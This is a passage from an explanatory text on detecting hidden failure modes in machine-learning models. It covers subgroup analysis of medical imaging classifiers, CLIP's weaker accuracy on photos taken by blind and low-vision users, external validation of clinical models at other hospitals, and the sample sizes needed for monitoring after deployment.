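AUC = Σ_k (share of cases in group k) × AUC_k

About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the less important group mostly determined the result. The formula gives 0.91 overall, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report 0.87, so the three figures probably don't come from exactly the same comparison. They didn't test the network on the same images with the drains edited out. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, which could account for some of the gap.

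In another of their datasets, a network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1 percent of 643 fractures. It found only 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical fractures, which are in the narrow neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13 percent of the fractures but roughly 7 of the 12 it missed. On X-rays of arms and hands, the AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants but 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The lower figure was partly due to the labels, which marked only 60 percent of the images with joint disease as abnormal.

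Listing subgroups in advance covers only those the person making the list thinks of, and new treatments can make the list out of date. Examining errors can reveal unexpected subgroups, but a rare one may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern. Estimates for small subgroups are also imprecise. With 38 cases and a true detection rate of 90 percent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The number of possible subgroups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give 1,024 combinations.

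A computer can search for subgroups instead. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the positive cases by their last-layer features and looked for groups with different error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where drains were present in 17 percent of the images in the high-error group and 84 percent in the low-error group. For bones and joints, the groups barely differed in how common implants or joint disease were.

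This search depends on the network's features. It could find drains because the network responded to them, but it would put fastened and open shirts in the same group if the network represented them alike. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) raise this objection and group images without using the network's features. They split each X-ray into fine and coarse patterns with a Fourier transform, measure the average strength at each level of detail, and group X-rays with similar profiles.

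The AUC of their networks varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label proportions, sometimes almost twice as much. Images with very unusual profiles often had a much lower AUC, but in some datasets it was higher, so an unusual profile isn't a reliable sign of failure. The method suits differences in sharpness, noise and equipment, but a fastened button changes only a few pixels and would hardly affect the profile of a whole photograph. Another method, which Tong and colleagues used with CLIP and DINOv2, is to look for pictures that a second encoder separates and the first doesn't. This works only if the second encoder represents the feature.

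Even when developers know which subgroups matter, they may not have recorded them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about each image. When researchers record the relevant property, they can find large differences in performance. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a comparison in which software outlining skin lesions scored 0.904 for overlap with the correct outline on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

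### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

The people who will use a system are another source of knowledge about the target. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on ORBIT and VizWiz, two collections of pictures that blind and low-vision people had taken with their phones. The versions named the right object 15 percentage points less often on these pictures than on pictures from the web. Larger networks had a smaller gap, but every version had one.

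They then estimated how much each problem with a picture lowered accuracy, holding the other recorded problems constant. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Problem | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Unusual viewpoint or rotation | −9 | −8 |
| Object partly covered | −9 | −14 |
| Too dark or too bright | −23 | −8 |

Poor framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but raised it in ORBIT. Massiceti and colleagues think this is because ORBIT's volunteers started each video with the camera close to the object. The object was often partly out of the frame, but also large and easy to recognise. So the measured effect of a property can depend on which other properties tend to occur with it, and a subgroup test on one dataset may not predict the result on another.

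CLIP's accuracy also depended on the kind of object shown. In the simpler videos of the ORBIT dataset, it recognised 58.9 percent of everyday objects but 41.8 percent of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. Captions in three large training collections mentioned the assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than the everyday ones.

Another experiment suggests that CLIP's image encoder could already distinguish most of these objects, and that the main difficulty was matching them to their names. The researchers averaged CLIP's frozen image features over five example pictures of each object, then assigned each new picture to the object with the nearest average. Accuracy rose to 86.2 percent for assistive objects and 88.3 percent for everyday ones. In cluttered scenes, it was 54.5 percent for assistive objects and 69.1 percent for everyday ones, and even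 40 examples didn't close the gap. Testing by subgroup can therefore show that a model fails without showing whether it lacks the relevant feature or doesn't use it.

### Testing at another site

*External validation* means testing a finished model on labelled data from a place or population not used in its development. It can catch failures that nobody predicted if they occur often enough in the new data.

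*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) evaluates a combination of several models trained on Asian data to identify high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose. On 382 records from three hospitals in Nigeria, its AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. In the third of patients with the highest glucose, the AUC was 0.581, with a confidence interval that included 0.5.

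More evidence is needed before blaming an ignored feature for this. The large errors in predicted risk may only reflect a different rate of high-risk pregnancies in these hospitals, which rescaling the predictions could correct without changing how the model ranks patients. The poor ranking among high-glucose patients is more serious, but some drop is expected in any group with similar glucose values, because glucose then helps the model less in telling patients apart. The choice of training data also mattered. Models trained on one Asian collection kept an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.816.

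A model that predicts delirium in hospital patients transferred much better. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports that its AUC was 0.94 at Mount Sinai Hospital, where researchers developed it, and 0.91 at Mount Sinai Morningside, where it ran without retraining. The hospitals' patients differed in age, ethnicity and reasons for admission. But both hospitals belong to the same health system, so this was an easier test than using the model at a hospital with different records and routines.

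How well a model transfers can depend on what it has to predict. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports that one type of network had an AUC of 0.864 at an outside site when it predicted kidney injury with no lead time, but 0.761 at 48 hours and 0.631 at 72 hours. At another site, deep networks had AUCs of at least 0.956 with no lead time, while two simpler methods scored below 0.69. In the Nigerian study, by contrast, simple logistic regression kept its performance better than more complex combinations of models, so simple models transfer better in some cases but not in all.

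Good average results can hide poor results at individual sites. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* combined 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus. The nine with external validation had an average sensitivity of 0.90, close to the 0.92 in studies that tested only on their own patients, but the expected range for a new external study was 0.32 to 0.99. Results for Parkinson's disease are similarly uneven. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists one brain-imaging model whose accuracy rose slightly at an outside hospital, from 96.4 to 98.2 percent, and one voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups left out of training.

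Such a drop can have several causes. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, recommends comparing the two sites' patients, measurement methods, treatments, outcome definitions, and missing data. Differences in many of these could lower a score even if the model had every feature it needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* cites an intensive-care model whose AUC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on outside data, and mentions several such differences as possible reasons. To show that an ignored feature was responsible, researchers would need to check whether a new readout can separate cases that differ in that feature but are otherwise similar.

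Preparing data for an external test can also remove the problem that the test is meant to find. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* retrained its kidney model using only the measurements that both sites recorded, because the outside database lacked some of the original ones. This makes the comparison fair, but it tests a different model and can't show whether a measurement that only one site records would have changed the answer.

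Even a good result applies only to the sites tested. *Multicenter validation of an explainable machine-learning model for APL, AMoL, and ALL* reports AUCs between 0.87 and 0.90 for a leukaemia model used unchanged at three outside hospitals. Those results make the model less risky to use at a similar fourth hospital, but it could still fail on a rare kind of patient who appeared at none of the three.

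### Monitoring after release

Some failures will appear only once the model is in use, because the target changes or because no test included the relevant cases. Monitoring the model's inputs and outputs takes little effort and can reveal a new camera or a sudden rise in positive answers, but it is less useful for detecting a change in something the model ignores. If a new supplier sends the factory more open shirts and no feature responds to fastening, the features and answers will look the same as before.

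Detecting this kind of failure requires correct labels for some of the model's cases, and the sample should include cases where the model was confident. If the model makes a certain mistake on a share q of all cases, the chance that n random checks miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/q checks. Suppose 1 percent of shirts have their buttons hidden under a strip of cloth, and the model gets half of these wrong. Then q is 0.005, and the factory needs about 600 checks for a 95 percent chance of seeing such an error. If an expert can name hidden buttons as a likely problem, the factory can check only those shirts and needs about six checks for the same chance.

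A model can also change the labels later used to judge it. After the delirium model went into use at Mount Sinai Morningside, the monthly detection rate rose from 9.23 to 19.59 percent, according to Yesil. Staff probably found more delirium because they used the alerts to choose whom to examine. But they may then examine other patients less closely, so cases the model misses are more likely to go unrecorded, and the model will look better than it is. To measure how many cases it misses, the hospital would have to examine a random sample of patients, whether or not the model had flagged them.
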